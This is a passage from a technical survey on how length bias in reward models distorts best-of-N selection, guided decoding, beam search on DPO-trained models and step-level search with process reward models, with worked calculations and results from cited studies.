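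Gui and colleagues also examine rewards that equal true quality plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, drawing more samples always improves quality. With Laplace errors, which are more often extreme, quality levels off. With even heavier-tailed errors, such as Student's t, the highest rewards come almost entirely from large errors, and quality eventually returns to that of a random sample. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) similarly concludes that best-of-N avoids severe collapse for one class of heavy-tailed rewards. But if the errors are largest for the worst answers, quality can fall below that of a random sample even when the errors are normal.

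A length bias could create this last pattern. Yano and colleagues consider tasks where each answer is either correct or incorrect, and assume that the rewards of each group are normal. If correct answers have the higher mean reward but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with N and later falls. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

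where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of correct answers, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of incorrect ones. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 3 and correct answers lead by 1.5 points on average. More samples then always help. Now add a hundredth of a point per token, and let the lengths of incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 200 tokens and those of correct answers 100, with the same mean. The standard deviations of the rewards become 3.61 and 3.16, and the incorrect answers catch up at about 300 samples. Length does this without being correlated with correctness at all.

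Researchers disagree about how common overoptimisation is. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. They found that incorrect responses often had more variable rewards than correct ones, and take this as a sign that overoptimisation is frequent. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. The top eighth of answers by reward was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. In one of these, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by N = 32. In three others, it fell from the first extra sample. They sampled only 32 answers per prompt, though, and warn that such a test can't rule out a decline at higher N.

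The effect of selection on accuracy depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per problem from the small language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Selecting answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary samples, while three larger reward models raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also used an OpenAssistant reward model, with a different language model. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On the reasoning benchmark BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. When they penalized answers unlike the language model's typical ones, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1% at N = 512.

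These declines don't show that length was the cause, but a preference for long answers could easily do harm on difficult reasoning tasks. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested reasoning models on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, and found that incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones. For most models, picking the shortest answer gave better results than picking the longest.

### Guiding each token

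Token-level guidance adds a weighted reward to the log-probability of each candidate next token, so the reward also affects when the program selects the end-of-text token and stops.

The methods differ mainly in how they score an unfinished text. ARGS, from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li in 2024, uses an ordinary reward model trained on complete responses. Reward-augmented decoding, from Deng and Raffel in 2023, trains the reward model on unfinished texts too, so it learns to predict the final score early. GenARM gives each token its own reward.

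Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a "prefix scorer" $V$ to predict the reward that the finished answer would receive on average if the original language model completed it. For a prompt $x$ and a text so far $y_{\le t}$, the probability of the next token $z$ becomes

$$\pi(z \mid x, y_{\le t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\; e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{\le t},\, z)}$$

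where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. They train the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE generates complete answers and uses each one's final reward as the target for all of its prefixes. CD-Q instead uses the scorer's own average prediction one token later as the target, and the actual reward once the text ends.

Scoring unfinished text with a reward model trained on finished answers can distort the decision to stop. Only the end-of-text token produces a finished text. If the reward model scores every unfinished text too low by the same amount $\delta$, the error cancels when the program compares two ordinary tokens, but not when it compares an ordinary token with the end-of-text token. If the program samples with a reward weight of $w$, the error multiplies the odds of stopping by $e^{w\delta}$ at every step.

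Even a moderate error has a large effect because it recurs at each token. A model that stops with probability 1% at each token writes answers averaging 100 tokens. With $w = 1$, scoring unfinished texts one point too low cuts the average to about 37 tokens, and scoring them one point too high raises it to about 270. A reward model that penalises unfinished sentences would therefore cause early stopping, even if it favours long answers when they are complete.

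Gui and colleagues found a related weakness with complete answers. When they gave a reward model answers to mathematics problems without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and dropped by 6 points by N = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear drop, so the unfamiliar format was probably at least part of the cause, and an answer that breaks off in the middle is also unfamiliar input.

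A prefix scorer avoids the distortion if its predictions are accurate. Suppose stopping after one sentence would earn a reward of 2.0, while answers that continue would earn 2.6 on average. The prefix scorer should give 2.6 to the sentence plus the first token of a continuation, whereas an ordinary reward model might give that fragment 0.5. But an accurate prefix scorer also reproduces the reward model's length bias. If the continuations earn 2.6 only because they are longer, the guidance still steers towards them.

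### How far can guidance move length?

Mudgal and colleagues tested this by using length as the reward. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward was $\log(T/1024)$, so doubling the length added 0.69 points. A small PaLM 2 model generated replies to Reddit conversations. Besides token-level guidance, they tried a blockwise version, which samples K short continuations, keeps the one with the highest score from the prefix scorer, and repeats this until the answer ends.

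With K = 6, blockwise guidance reached about the same average length as best-of-50. When length is the reward, $\rho$ is 1, so under the normal formula the longest of 50 samples is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.27 for the longest of 6. Choosing repeatedly among six options therefore increased length much more than choosing once among six complete answers. Blockwise guidance worked well only with the CD-Q scorer. The CD-FUDGE scorer predicted final lengths less accurately, and its blockwise version did worse. The CD-Q scorer also lengthened the replies of a larger PaLM 2 model without retraining, so a preference learned with one language model can carry over to another.

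Replies also grew longer when the reward targeted helpfulness and harmlessness rather than length. Adding a length penalty kept the length unchanged but lowered the win rate against the original model. Another language model judged the replies, so the lower win rate could reflect missing content or the judge's preference for longer replies.

Best-of-N is less exposed because it can choose only among answers the language model has already produced. If an answer of a certain length has probability $p$, the chance that best-of-N returns one is at most $Np$, however high its reward. Guidance changes the probabilities at every step, and these changes accumulate. Mudgal and colleagues measure the drift from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-N, it is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 3.6 at N = 100. For blockwise guidance, the same limit applies to each block, with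 K in place of N, so the total limit grows with the length of the answer. At K = 6, it is 0.96 for one block and 7.7 for eight.

A model with a 1% chance of stopping at each step exceeds 1,000 tokens in about one of every 23,000 answers. If a one-point scoring error reduces its odds of stopping at each step, about one answer in 41 exceeds that length. Best-of-N would need about 575 samples to return answers that long at the same rate, even if it always picked the longest.

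## Why do outputs grow longer when beam search runs on a preference-trained model?

The guidance methods in the previous section add a separate reward to the language model's probabilities. Developers can instead train the language model on preference pairs, so that its probabilities reflect the reward. A beam search for its most probable text is then also a search for high reward. In a 2024 experiment, wide beams made such a model's outputs longer, whereas they had made translations shorter.

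### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a copy of a reference model, which is usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers. Solving the earlier formula for the ideal steered model for its reward, and leaving out the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in comparisons, gives the implicit reward

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

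where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. DPO inserts it into the usual loss for reward models, with $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A small $\beta$ requires large changes in probability. For a predicted preference of 73%, the preferred answer must score one point higher than the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, producing this gap requires training to shift the relative probability of the two answers by a factor of about 22,000.

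The implicit reward tends to be less accurate than a separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that it matched the preference labels 57% of the time on WebGPT and 62% on Stack Exchange, compared with 62% and 70% for their ordinary reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reached the same conclusion with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

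### Why a search for likely text is a search for reward

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend this relationship from whole answers to single tokens. Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the text so far, and $a_t$ the next token. The value $V^*(s_t)$ is the reward that the ideal trained model can still expect from that point on, minus $\beta$ times its future drift from the reference model. The ideal model $\pi^*$ then satisfies

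$$\beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

A token is therefore probable if it earns a reward, if the reference model considers it probable, or if it improves the prospects for the rest of the text. When we add up this equation over the tokens $a_0$ to $a_K$, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last values remain:

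$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_{K+1}) = V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A reward-guided search would try to maximise the left side, which combines the reward so far, the reference model's log-probability and the value of the best continuations. The right side is $\beta$ times the likelihood score under the trained model, plus a constant for the prompt. Both sides rank partial texts identically, so beam search doesn't need a separate prefix scorer like the one Mudgal and colleagues trained.

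In the earlier example, the reward model scored "I am" at 1.0 and "yes I am" at 1.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, an ideal trained model would make "yes I am" about one and a half times as probable as "I am", and a search for the most probable text would return the longer answer.

A DPO model is always optimal for its own implicit reward, but in practice that reward does not perfectly match users' preferences. Beam search looks for the model's most probable text, so it also exploits any errors in the reward.

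### What more beams did

Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model. They fine-tuned it to summarise Reddit posts and then trained it with DPO on human comparisons of summaries, using three values of $\beta$. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with those people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more than five, the summaries quickly grew longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long texts. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as overoptimisation of the learned reward.

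Some of the initial gain may come from less random decoding. The paper lists settings for random sampling, so the single-beam summaries were probably random samples. Switching to five beams would then also have removed much of the randomness, which could help a small model even without preference training. Running beam search on the reference model would have separated this effect from that of preference training, but the paper reports no such test.

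Its appendix prints summaries of three posts from the model trained with $\beta = 0.1$. Their lengths in words are as follows.

| Post | 1 beam | 5 beams | 20 beams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-taught illustrator thinking about college | 32 | 43 | 51 |
| A mother pricked by a used syringe at work | 39 | 55 | 200 |
| A security guard who helped a man in a wheelchair | 33 | 48 | 48 |

The 20-beam summary of the syringe post is complete after 62 words, but the output continues with "A:" and copies the post from its first sentence, mistakes included. It breaks off mid-sentence, presumably because the post and summary together had reached the 512-token limit. The five-beam summaries of the syringe and wheelchair posts copy less, each ending with one sentence taken word for word from the post. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a few outputs that don't stop when the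 summary is complete could account for much of the growth in average length.

Rafailov and colleagues also found the effect in a 6-billion-parameter model that CarperAI had trained with PPO, rather than DPO, on the same summarisation data. Two beams raised the win rate and shortened the summaries, but five and seven beams lengthened them and lowered the win rate. Runs with larger beams ran out of memory.

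### DPO lengthens answers without a search

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the same model and Reddit data, along with Anthropic's dialogue data. They used ordinary sampling rather than beam search. Preferred summaries in the Reddit data averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

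A rough calculation shows how a small length gap in the preference data could make outputs much longer. Suppose the reward rises by $c$ points per token, and the lengths of answers to the same prompt vary normally with variance $\sigma^2$. Preferred answers will then be about $c\sigma^2$ tokens longer than rejected ones. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which raises the average length by $c\sigma^2/\beta$, or roughly the gap in the data divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2.7 tokens lengthens the average answer by 27 tokens, from about 37 to 64. At $\beta = 0.5$, the increase is only about 5 tokens.

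This assumes that the reward keeps rising at the same rate for lengths that are rare in the data, such as 64 tokens, which is about two standard deviations above the average. Park and colleagues also blame behaviour outside the range of the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the trained model's own answers.

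Part of that contrast would arise even without a preference for length. On average, a model gives its own samples a higher probability than the reference model does, so each token of a sample adds to the implicit reward on average, and longer samples accumulate more. For answers typical of the reference model, the average contribution is negative, so longer answers get a lower reward. This could hide a real preference for length when the reward is measured on dataset answers.

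Selecting answers by implicit reward strongly favours long ones. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt and used the implicit reward to pick the best and worst for another round of training. The best answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the worst. When 0.023 points per character were subtracted from the reward, the best answers averaged 21 characters shorter than the worst. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training procedure is sensitive to length, and proposes a variant that shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

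Park and colleagues instead subtract $\alpha$ points per token from the reward the model is meant to maximise. This adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. When people preferred the longer answer, the added term accounts for part of that preference, so training raises the answer's probability less. Models trained this way with a small $\beta$ matched the average answer length of ordinary DPO models with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

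The correction also changed how training progressed. On dialogue, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the length term, the win rate rose throughout two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. GPT-4 was again the judge, so the early peak may partly reflect its bias toward longer answers.

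### Did the software divide by length?

The growth under beam search remains puzzling, because the derivation ranks texts by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities, without dividing by length. DPO can make stopping less probable, but it cannot give any token a probability above 1. Its implicit reward for a token can therefore at most cancel the reference model's loss on that token, so adding a token never raises the sum. Results from translation suggest that a wider beam should have found more early endings.

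One explanation is that the software divided each text's score by its length. Rafailov and colleagues do not say whether it did, but they describe switching to beam search as a one-line change to the code, and they got the PPO model from Hugging Face. If they used Hugging Face's Transformers library with its default setting, the scores were divided by length. The other explanation is that, because of preference training, ending a text was improbable and copying barely lowered its score.

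Suppose a summary has 50 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.3 at that point. The output could instead continue by copying 200 tokens of the post, with a loss of only 0.05 each. The copy is cut off at the token limit, so its score includes no loss for an end-of-text token.

| Score | Stop after the summary | Copy up to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −41.2 | −50.0 |
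| Sum divided by length | −0.81 | −0.20 |

Division makes the copy win easily, as it did with the repeated tokens in the earlier translation example. Under the plain sum, the copy wins only if the end-of-text token has a probability below about 1 in 22,000. But if each copied token lowers the sum by only 0.01, the copy wins when that probability is below 14%. The plain sum could therefore also produce copying if the copied text is predictable enough.

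However, this would require very unusual behaviour from the model. Under the plain sum, the copied version can outscore the summary only if the model, at the end of the summary, is more likely to produce exactly that copied passage than to stop. In the syringe example, the passage is 137 words long. The search could also return the copied version if the beam had dropped the version that stopped, but a beam of 20 makes this less likely. A researcher with the trained model could compute the two probabilities without running a search.

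Evidence from other models suggests that dividing scores by length and preference training could reinforce each other. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token. The correlation was 0.59 after DPO. After their own training method, described below, it was 0.34, about the same as before preference training. Longer answers thus tended to lose less log-probability per token, and DPO seems to strengthen this pattern. A search that divides by length rewards these answers, whereas with a plain sum, an answer four times as long would tie only if it lost a quarter as much per token. These figures come from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model given general instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about Pythia's summaries.

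Dividing by length is unlikely to be the whole cause, because outputs in the translation experiments described earlier stayed too short even with it. Most plausibly, preference training made long continuations more probable and division by length then favoured them, but the published settings are not enough to confirm this. Neither effect clearly explains why using two beams shortened the PPO model's summaries. If the single-beam summaries were random samples, searching with two beams may have removed some rambling ones.

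Repeating the run without normalisation would settle the question. In Transformers, this means setting `length_penalty` to 0, which makes the divisor 1 for every length. If the summaries no longer grow as the beam widens, dividing by length is necessary for the effect. If they still grow, the model's probabilities are enough to cause it. Running the reference model with both settings would also show how much preference training contributes. The results should include the number of outputs that reach the token limit, since a few of these can dominate the average length.

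If the software divided scores by length, the final choice among finished texts no longer maximised the reward in the derivation. The growth in the original result would then be partly due to a software setting, and would be weaker evidence that the search had overoptimised the learned reward.

### Dividing by length during training

Developers can also build length normalisation into preference training. SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues propose, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability as its reward:

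$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

SimPO scores an answer by its log-probability divided by its length, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. If the reward were the plain sum of token log-probabilities, a long preferred answer would start at a disadvantage because each additional token lowers the sum. Training would have to raise its token probabilities sharply to compensate. Without the division by length, the correlation between average log-probability and length rose to 0.82.

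Meng and colleagues tested SimPO with and without the division by length in two settings. Mistral-Base had only basic chat training and learned from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Mistral-Instruct was a released chat model that learned from pairs of its own answers, ranked by a reward model. Removing the division lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral-Instruct. Answers became 26% longer for Mistral-Base but 6% shorter for Mistral-Instruct, so average length can't account for the whole loss. The paper also reports long, repetitive passages.

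An appendix applies the same division to DPO's implicit reward. Arena-Hard in the table is a set of 500 technical problems.

| Measure | Mistral-Base, DPO → normalised DPO | Mistral-Instruct, DPO → normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 15.1% → 21.0% | 26.8% → 21.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 12.5% → 17.7% | 24.9% → 20.9% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 10.4% → 15.2% | 16.3% → 15.6% |

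Normalisation clearly helped in only one setting. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the data, because preferred answers in UltraFeedback tended to be longer, while the two answers in each Mistral-Instruct pair had similar lengths. They add that the reference model in DPO already offsets some of the effect of length. The first explanation is uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe the length differences in UltraFeedback as almost unbiased, though the two papers may have used different pairs from the dataset. The settings also differ in their starting models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data.

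Some developers still normalise the implicit reward. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, did this when training a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics, so that differences in length would not affect the reward. They report no comparison with ordinary DPO, but their results suggest that solutions still became longer. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens, the DPO stage raised accuracy on the competition problems of BeyondAIME from 59.4% to 66.0%. With half that limit, it lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.3%. Longer solutions would explain this difference, because the smaller limit would cut more of them off, but the two evaluations also differed in a technical setting. The preferred solutions in the training data came from a much larger model than the rejected ones, so the model may have learned to reason for longer because that worked better.

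## How does length distort search guided by step-by-step scores?

Process reward models score each step of a partial solution, so a search program can drop a weak attempt before the language model finishes it. Length can distort this search if a single step scores well because it is wordy, or if a whole solution scores well because of how many steps it has.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, describe a typical beam search over steps, which they ran on 500 competition mathematics problems with a PaLM 2 model. The program samples N first steps, scores them and keeps the best N/M. It then samples M next steps for each one it kept, which brings the number of candidates back to N, and scores again. With N = 16 and M = 4, it keeps four partial solutions per round and extends each in four ways. This continues until the solutions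 end or 40 rounds have passed. Finally, the program adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. (The paper calls M the beam width, but the usual meaning is the number of candidates kept, here N/M.)

In step-by-step search, unfinished candidates in the same round may differ in length by dozens of tokens, which doesn't happen in beam search over tokens. A bias toward long or short steps can therefore affect every round.

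### Rules for combining step scores

A program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number to compare finished solutions. The table compares five rules for doing this on four made-up solutions. The second solution is the first with four trivial steps added, such as restating the question.

| Rule | Steps scored 0.6 and 0.9 | The same, plus four trivial steps at 0.99 | Five steps at 0.95 | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
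|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 1.50 | 5.46 | 4.75 | 19.00 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the step scores favours solutions with few steps. Five steps at 0.95 each have a product more than twice that of twenty such steps, although every step is equally good. The product also depends on how the solution is divided into steps, so merging two steps at 0.95 into one that also scores 0.95 raises it by 5% without changing the wording.

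Whether this preference is a fault depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and longer solutions do have more chances to go wrong. But Snell and colleagues had the language model complete each partial solution 16 times and trained their process reward model on the share of completions that reached the right answer. Such a score already reflects the earlier steps. If a solution has an 80% chance of success after each of its five steps, its score should be 0.8, but the product is 0.33 because it counts the same 20% chance of failure five times.

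The mean step score is the same for five equally good steps as for twenty, but it rises whenever a new step scores above the current average. Adding the four trivial steps raises the doubtful solution's mean from 0.75 to 0.91, even though its weak step is unchanged. Normalising a likelihood score by length has the same weakness.

If a solution is scored by its minimum step score, adding trivial steps gains nothing, because the weakest step still sets the score. This rule also favours short solutions, since each extra step is another chance of a low score, but it does so much less than the product. If step scores vary evenly between 0.8 and 1, going from five steps to twenty lowers the expected minimum from 0.83 to 0.81 and the expected product from 0.59 to 0.12.

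The sum favors length most, since any step with a positive score raises it. In the table, the padded solution has a higher sum than the five good steps. A similar problem arises in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues argue that the usual practice of summing future step rewards leads models to produce high-reward steps instead of solving the problem. They propose a rule based on the minimum instead.

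The last-step rule ignores the number of steps. It uses the process reward model like an ordinary reward model that scores the whole answer, so any length bias in that final score directly affects the search.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared these rules on 23 mathematics benchmarks in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They sampled eight solutions to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and returned the one with the best combined score. Average accuracy was 72.7% for the last-step rule, 72.2% for the minimum, 72.1% for the mean and 72.0% for the product, and these differences could be due to chance. The maximum (68.8%) and the sum (67.6%) were significantly worse, and both were below the 71.4% for a simple majority vote among the eight answers.

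The sum and the maximum are the only two rules under which an extra step can never lower the score, so a preference for long solutions probably contributed to their poor results. The maximum also ignores every step except the best one. The near-tie among the other four rules suggests that their length preferences matter little when a program picks among eight ordinary samples. A search that actively looks for high scores could exploit these preferences more.

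Snell and colleagues also got better results from the last-step rule than from the minimum or the product. They think their results differ from earlier work, which favoured the minimum, because of their training targets.

### Filler steps and one-step solutions

Experiments by Snell and colleagues gave early evidence that strong search can distort length in both directions. Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N with few samples, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind. On the easier problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On harder problems, except the very hardest, beam search stayed ahead.

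They think the search was exploiting errors in the process reward model. It sometimes added repetitive steps with little content to the end of a solution, and sometimes returned solutions of only one or two steps. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy either pattern explains.

In one printed example, the problem is to find how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two conversion rates. The first six steps reach the correct answer, 40, with scores that rise from 0.21 to 0.92. The solution then continues with remarks like "And we're done!", and the next six steps all score 0.90 or 0.91. These extra steps would raise the mean score from 0.54 to 0.72 and cut the product of the scores almost in half. They barely change the solution's score under the last-step rule, which the search used.

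The high scores for the filler are not clearly wrong. The model estimates the chance that the solution ends in the right answer, and an unnecessary remark hardly changes that chance once the answer is there. But the score does not reward stopping. In this example, the filler wasted computation but did not make the answer wrong.

Multiplying step scores can't explain the very short solutions, because the search did not multiply them. They probably arise because the search compares finished answers with solutions that have barely begun. In the same example, the first three steps of the correct solution scored between 0.21 and 0.32. If another candidate had guessed a wrong answer in its first step and the model had given that guess 0.4, the guess would have ranked above all three. Good solutions often have low scores at the start, so a small scoring error can end the search early.

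Later studies also found effects in both directions. Cinquin and colleagues report that tree searches returned solutions with fewer steps and tokens than best-of-N did. In an experiment described below, search with a different process reward model nearly doubled the length of solutions to school mathematics problems. The studies used different language models and baselines, so their results do not contradict each other, but they show that step-by-step guidance has no fixed effect on length.

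### Wordy steps and the CoLD correction

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether process reward models give higher scores to longer steps when the content stays the same. Steps were lengthened either by repeating the text within a step or by having the language model DeepSeek rewrite it in more words with the same meaning and logic. The longer versions consistently scored higher. The result for repeated text is especially good evidence, because repetition cannot make a step more correct or add an explanation.

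This preference can add up quickly in a search. Suppose solutions have ten steps, step lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 tokens, and score and length have a correlation of 0.3. Picking the highest-scoring of four candidates at every step adds about 62 tokens to the solution, compared with about 20 for picking the highest-scoring of four complete solutions when total score and total length have the same correlation.

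CoLD combines three corrections. The simplest subtracts a length penalty from the reward $r(x)$ of a step $x$ with $\ell(x)$ tokens:

$$r^*(x) = r(x) - \alpha\,\ell(x)$$

The next is a bias estimator, a separate model $b(x)$ that learns how much of the reward comes from length. The program multiplies its output by a constant and subtracts the result from the reward. Zheng and colleagues train the estimator to remove the correlation between corrected reward and length within two separate groups, correct steps and incorrect steps. If correct steps are longer on average, the corrected reward can therefore still reflect that difference. A second training term keeps the corrected reward useful for telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

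The third correction trains the process reward model and the estimator together. Training pushes the reward away from any correlation with length and pushes the estimator towards one. The final score is

$$r^*(x) = \big(r(x) - c\big)\,\sigma\big(b(x)\big)$$

with a little noise added to the estimator's input. The constant $c$ matters more than its description as the strength of the correction suggests. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at $c = 1.1$, which worked well for all three language models tested, the first factor is always negative. If $b$ rises with length, longer steps then always lose. At $c = 0.7$, the best value for one of the models, a step with a reward of 0.9 gains from length. A low value can therefore bring back the preference that the method is meant to remove.

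Zheng and colleagues tested the corrections with best-of-16, using the minimum rule. Each set of 16 contained eight ordinary solutions and eight artificially lengthened ones. The table shows averages over two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, for solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Corrections | Accuracy | Length of the chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 398 |
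| Bias estimator | 58.2% | 414 |
| Penalty and estimator | 60.1% | 315 |
| Estimator and joint training | 60.7% | 366 |
| All three | 61.5% | 258 |

For two smaller language models, all three corrections together raised accuracy by 1.1 points each and shortened the chosen solutions by 31% and 21%.

The drop in length is larger than one should expect in normal use, because half the solutions in every set were padded, and a program that merely avoided those would return much shorter ones. The gain in accuracy is more informative. Padding should not change a solution's answer, so the gain must come from better choices between different solutions. However, joint training changes the whole process reward model and might have improved it in ways unrelated to length. Chance also affects the measured gain, since a single accuracy figure on the 500 problems of MATH500 has a standard error of about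 two points.

The test also provides little evidence about filler steps. Zheng and colleagues made existing steps longer but did not add new ones, and extra steps can't raise a solution's score under the minimum rule anyway. If a program averages the scores, a penalty per token corrects for wordy steps but barely deters short filler, so the preference for many steps remains. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, a 100-token step loses 0.1, but a four-token remark scored 0.9 loses only 0.004 and still raises the average of most solutions.

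### Using a language model to score steps

Training a process reward model requires labels for individual steps. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, avoid this by using a large language model to score the work of a small one. The large model only computes how probable each candidate continuation is.

A plain sum of log-probabilities favours short steps, so they divide it by the number of tokens. To check for any remaining length bias, they split the small model's solutions into steps and plotted this average against step length for the first two steps. Longer steps scored higher on all three benchmarks they checked.

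The cause is probably that later tokens are easy to predict and raise the average, as in the long product titles that Li and colleagues studied. If the first token scores −2 and each later one −0.1, a 10-token step averages −0.29 and a 40-token step averages −0.15. However, the plots compare steps from different problems, and problems with long opening steps may be more predictable. The plots therefore do not prove that the longer of two candidates for the same step would score higher.

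Chegini and Feizi avoid the issue by cutting the text into chunks of equal length. In each round, the small model samples k chunks of L tokens, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Their simpler method uses the large model's average log-probability. The contrastive version subtracts the small model's average, which favours chunks that the large model finds more plausible than the small one does:

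$$S(c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\Big[\log \pi_{\text{large}}(c \mid h) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}(c \mid h)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is the chunk and $h$ is the text so far. Using chunks of equal length removes length from the comparison, except when a chunk ends the solution. That chunk may be shorter than $L$, so the decision to stop can still depend on length.

The table gives accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model guided by one with 32 billion parameters, with k = 32 and L = 20. Best-of-32 uses the same average log-probability to choose among complete solutions.

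| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Search with a process reward model | Chunks, large model only | Chunks, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.7% | 80.7% | 92.3% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| MATH | 63.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| Minerva Math | 26.1% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| AMC23 | 34.2% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 50.8% |
| AIME24 | 4.4% | 3.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |

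AMC23 and AIME24 have only 40 and 30 problems, so their figures are rough even after averaging over three runs. With Llama models of 1 and 70 billion parameters, the contrastive method scored 83.9% on GSM8K, against 77.3% for the process reward model. When a 72-billion-parameter model guided a stronger small model with 7 billion parameters, the process reward model did slightly better, averaging 65.2% against 63.7% for the contrastive method.

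These results show that chunk scoring works, but they don't show that equal length is the reason. Chegini and Feizi did not test this directly by running their method with natural steps of varying length. They attribute the poor results of best-of-32 to choosing among finished solutions, which is too late to prevent early mistakes. Complete solutions also differ in length, so the bias they found in steps could have contributed.

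On GSM8K with k = 8, the process reward model and the contrastive method were almost equally accurate, at 86.0% and 85.7%. But solutions averaged 311 tokens with the process reward model and 173 with the contrastive method, compared with 159 for the small model alone. The extra tokens brought no visible benefit, which is consistent with length exploitation. On Minerva Math, the process reward model gave longer solutions (773 tokens against 524) and lower accuracy. On MATH and AIME24, however, it shortened the small model's solutions. The large model also produces concise solutions, and guidance by its probabilities probably passes on some of that style.

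### Mistakes that accumulate with depth

The problems so far arise because the score changes with the number of words or steps. Search can also fail because the scores contain random errors. Dalal and colleagues attribute the harm from wide beams to these errors, using an extreme-value argument, meaning one about the largest of many random values.

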